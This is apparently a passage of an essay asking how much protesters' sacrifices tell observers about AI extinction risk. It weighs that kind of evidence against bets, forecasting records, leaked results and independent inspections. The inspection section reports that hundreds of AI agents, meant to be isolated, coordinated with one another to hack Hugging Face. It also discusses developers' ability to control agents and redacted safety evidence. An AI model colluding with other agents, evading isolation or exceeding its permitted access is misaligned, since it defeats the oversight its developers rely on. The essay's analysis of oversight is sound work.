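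An experiment could test how a protester's sacrifice affects what audiences believe. Participants would read about a man who warns that AI could cause extinction. Half would learn that he had fasted for 30 days and half that he had written a post. Within each half, some would read that he was a former AI researcher and the rest that he was a shopkeeper. The researchers would then ask separately whether he believes what he says, whether he is in a position to know, and how likely extinction is.

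If the fast raised only the answers to the question about belief, audiences would be treating it purely as evidence of sincerity. If it also made the shopkeeper seem more knowledgeable, they would be wrongly treating it as evidence of expertise. The study would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 50% in the share who think extinction is a serious possibility, and many more to show whether the researcher's fast was more persuasive than the shopkeeper's. That is a large survey experiment, but it would cost far less than pollsters have already spent on national polls whose questions can't be compared.

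## What would be stronger evidence of the risk than sacrifice

Good evidence for a claim is harder to produce if the claim is false. The woman who guesses the weather from her neighbour's umbrella would do better with a barometer. Its reading depends on air pressure rather than on anyone's expectations, so it rarely drops before a dry day. By contrast, going a month without food is equally hard whether AI is safe or about to kill everyone.

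Bets, forecasting records, disclosed facts and independent inspections all come closer to the barometer, though each has gaps when the claim is about extinction.

### Bets

A bet costs more to people who are wrong. But if Alice bets Bob that the world will end next year, she can't collect if she is right, so she has no reason to bet however certain she is. The forum post *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. Bob pays Alice at the start, so she can spend the money right away, and she pays him back with extra if the world survives.

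The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet about AI extinction risk in January 2017. Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth.

Suppose a believer receives $S$ now and repays $R$ if the world survives, and let $p$ be their credence that it won't. Ignoring interest, the bet breaks even when

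$$S = (1 - p) \times R, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p = 1 - \frac{S}{R}$$

Someone who takes $100 now and agrees to pay back $200 in 2030 breaks even if the chance that AI ends the world by then is 50%. Only people who think AI is more likely than not to do so should expect to gain from the bet.

Interest lowers that figure, because the believer can use the money for 13 years. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* calls it primarily a bet that interest rates, after inflation, will stay below 5.5% a year. At that rate, $100 would double by 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet with the same end date. He paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. The table shows the lowest credence that makes each bet worth taking, treating the second as a four-year loan.

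| Yearly return on money, after inflation | 2017 bet | 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

Colbourn's bet is stronger evidence of fear, since few people can double their money in four years by other means. But $250 is a small sum, and someone might risk it for the fun or the publicity. Yudkowsky had another motive for betting. Caplan has never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky asked him to mention that the bet was an attempt to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to save the world.

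Larger bets are hard to arrange. If Alice spends the money, Bob may never get it back, but if she keeps enough in the bank to repay him, she gains nothing from being right. She could pledge her house as security, spend the money and lose the house only if the world survived, but few people would do that for a bet.

Caplan adds that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, which he thinks they would do if they took their view seriously. That is a fair challenge to anyone who is nearly certain of doom by 2030. It is much weaker against someone who thinks there is a 10% chance within ten years, because a risk of that size hardly changes the value of a later payment. People trying to prevent the catastrophe also hope to succeed, and they would then have to repay the debt. For similar reasons, someone who puts the risk at 20% should refuse Colbourn's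 terms, even though a 20% risk is terrifying.

A bet also has two sides. Caplan bet on survival and Yudkowsky on doom, so an observer who hears of the bet learns that two people disagree and are willing to risk money on it. To learn who is right, she would have to know which of them is the better judge. Past bets on other questions could help her decide, but bets on extinction can't, because no one would be left to see the pessimist win.

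Bets on nearer events avoid this problem. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes his bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI has dramatic effects on the world by the end of 2044. World output growing to several times its earlier size would count. Either man could be alive to collect. But Karnofsky would also win if AI made everyone rich, so his winning wouldn't show that AI was dangerous.

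### Forecasting records

Someone who misunderstands AI will struggle to publish ten dated forecasts that mostly come true. Suppose someone who understands AI gets 70% of such forecasts right, and someone who doesn't gets 40%. If the forecasts are independent, the first person is about six times as likely as the second to get exactly seven out of ten right.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI equity, has one of the fullest forecasting records among people who have made a costly protest over AI. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the AI progress he expected. Four years later, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that someone who missed the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". The post's writer was hardly neutral, having helped Kokotajlo write a sequel, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

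The sequel, *AI 2027*, made more precise predictions, and its creators have scored the ones for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved in the predicted direction, but at about 65% of the predicted pace. Progress predicted to take 12 months therefore took about 18.

The forecasters seem to have chosen the harsher way to grade their own work, though self-graders may be generous. The LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that averaging over individual predictions, instead of over categories, would have given 75%, or 84% by the median. The forecasters thought this a worse indicator. At the 65% of the predicted pace that they reported, the scenario's leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing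 power and staff to delay it further.

Later evidence fits the scenario better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in November that AI was speeding up AI research several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). This doesn't contradict the February scoring, which combined many measures, because his conclusion covers only one.

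How far does this success carry over to extinction? To see the problem, split the forecast in two:

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{superhuman AI}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{superhuman AI})$$

Suppose an observer sees a 30% chance that superhuman AI is coming and a 10% chance that it would cause extinction if it came, so her credence in extinction is 3%. If Kokotajlo's forecasting record leads her to double the chance of its arrival to 60%, her credence in extinction rises to 6%. Even if she became certain that superhuman AI was coming, her credence would rise only to 10%, because his forecasts about the pace of progress don't bear on what such AI would do. Kokotajlo gives a 70% chance of catastrophe. If that catastrophe would have to come from superhuman AI, he must think such AI would have at least a 70% chance of causing it if it arrived. He and critics such as Gary Marcus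 disagree most about how likely superhuman AI would be to cause catastrophe.

A 2022 tournament gives some idea of how the two kinds of forecast are related. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, who have proven records on other questions, and experts in the risks concerned (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been settled (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*), and the two groups had done about equally well overall.

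The experts and superforecasters differed on AI. Longterm Wiki reports that the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the AI progress that happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. So the group that was less surprised by AI's progress thought extinction was about eight times as likely. But both groups were surprised, and many of the experts may have gone into the field because they were already afraid, which would explain their higher figure without making it more accurate.

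### Disclosure

Sometimes a protester can release direct evidence, such as the results of a failed safety test. If the test never took place, the researcher would have to forge the results, and the company or its other employees could expose the forgery. Once observers have the results, knowing how much the researcher gave up adds no further evidence of the risk. Kokotajlo's report about Microsoft's test in India, which the company eventually confirmed, was useful in this way.

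Leaked results can still mislead, because the leaker chooses which ones to release. If a company runs 1,000 tests on a safe model and 1% look alarming by chance, a worried employee will have ten alarming results to pick from. To judge the model's risk, an observer also needs to see the other 990 results.

Companies publish evidence about their own models too, and outsiders can find mistakes in it. In May, METR, the outside evaluator that Tomek Korbak had dealt with at OpenAI, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) objected that the staff survey behind this conclusion was too small and badly framed, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that a resignation could not have revealed. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on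 Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

But outsiders can check only what a company chooses to publish. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which had read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

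### Independent inspection

An inspector can gather evidence without relying on a protester's honesty, courage or judgement. In August 2026, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face (METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)). They spent six days at the company. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and coordinate.

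OpenAI had published its own account shortly before. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that OpenAI's account mostly confirmed what people already knew, and he was astonished by how much more the inspectors had found. Their findings also bear on whether developers can control AI agents, a part of the argument that forecasts of AI progress leave out. If control were easy, hundreds of agents would be less likely to cooperate against their developer's wishes, though such cooperation is still far from causing extinction.

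METR's largest inspection, at Anthropic, began on 12 August, almost four weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned, and ended on 29 October. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

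This kind of evidence could help settle Nathan Lambert's dispute with believers in recursive self-improvement over whether people will remain bottlenecks. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also examined the bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the details.

Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts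 among the missing material. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

Readers of the public version therefore have to trust METR's judgement, as they would a protester's. Suppose METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it was happening and 10% of the time if it wasn't. Its report then has a likelihood ratio of 8, and readers would need to see the evidence themselves to justify a larger update.

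METR gives observers more to judge by than most protesters can. It took no payment from Anthropic, gave a range as well as a single figure, and disclosed that Anthropic had offered one team member a job, which they declined. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which makes its conclusion stronger evidence, just as a convert's fear is stronger evidence than a lifelong believer's. But METR depends on companies for access and acknowledges that criticising redactions could reduce that access.

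A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the redacted evidence. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same title. He argued that a reason not to publish the material was not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agreed, a second group of readers could check METR's reasoning without revealing the company's secrets to rivals.

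Inspections also depend on the company's consent. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR access much like an employee's. A month earlier, it had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, Ruberry reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). As long as companies can choose their inspectors, observers should expect to see more of the inspections that companies thought they would pass. A subpoena would avoid this problem, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to issue one for the full METR report.

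### Why a weak signal can justify a close look

A protest that barely changes an observer's estimate of the risk can still change what she should do next. Suppose a government fears an AI disaster that would cost $5 trillion. A $100 billion precaution would prevent it, so the precaution is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 2%. An inspection would give an alarming result 80% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it weren't.

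If the government's credence is 0.1%, the inspection is worthless to it, because even an alarming result would raise its credence only to 1.6%, which is too low to act on. If a protest with a likelihood ratio of 2 first raised its credence to 0.2%, an alarming result would then raise it to 3.1%, and the government would act. In expectation, acting on alarming results would prevent about $7.8 billion of net losses and waste about $5 billion on false alarms. The protest would therefore raise the value of the inspection from zero to up to $2.9 billion.

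| Credence before inspection | Credence after an alarming result | Most the inspection is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | Nothing |
| 0.2% | 3.1% | $2.9 billion |
| 1% | 14% | $34 billion |
| 5% | 46% | $41 billion |
| 10% | 64% | Nothing |

In the last row, the government should take the precaution whatever the inspectors find, because even a reassuring result would leave its credence above 2%. Anyone that worried can reasonably object that more checks would only cause delay. The inspection is most useful to people with intermediate credences, who would act differently depending on the result.

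Real inspections cost far less than these sums. METR's eleven-week inspection at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's working time. It measured the speed of research but not whether the results would be lethal. Even a partial check like this can be well worth the money when it costs so little.

High stakes alone don't justify an inspection. Anyone can claim that something will destroy the world, and investigating every such claim would leave a government little time for anything else. The inspection also has to be informative. If alarming results were equally likely whether or not the danger was real, the inspection would be worthless, however likely or terrible the disaster seemed. This favours claims about AI over most prophecies, including William Miller's for 1844, because investigators can examine models, records and test results.

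### Whether attention rewards the wrong thing

If fasting is a good way to get a claim investigated, more people will fast. Some may do it for the attention, which makes the next fast weaker evidence of sincerity. Critics worry more about the sincere protesters, who could starve themselves for longer each time the public gets used to the last record. People with other causes would also notice that fasting works, and officials might end up choosing what to investigate by how long people had fasted.

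One answer is to give attention to the argument instead of the person, so that someone who wanted to be famous would get little out of it. The nuclear regulator did this in 1976 when it sent the engineers' concerns to its safety committee. A newspaper could likewise report a hunger strike in two paragraphs and spend the rest of the article on whether AI is speeding up its own development, including METR's figures and Lambert's objections.

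A sincere striker would still gain a lot from this reply, since an investigation may be exactly what they wanted. The reply removes most of the reason to fake a hunger strike but leaves sincere people a reason to go on one. To remove that reason too, officials would have to investigate an equally good argument just as quickly when it arrived by letter. Routine inspections of every leading AI company would go further still, because they would happen whether or not anyone was fasting.
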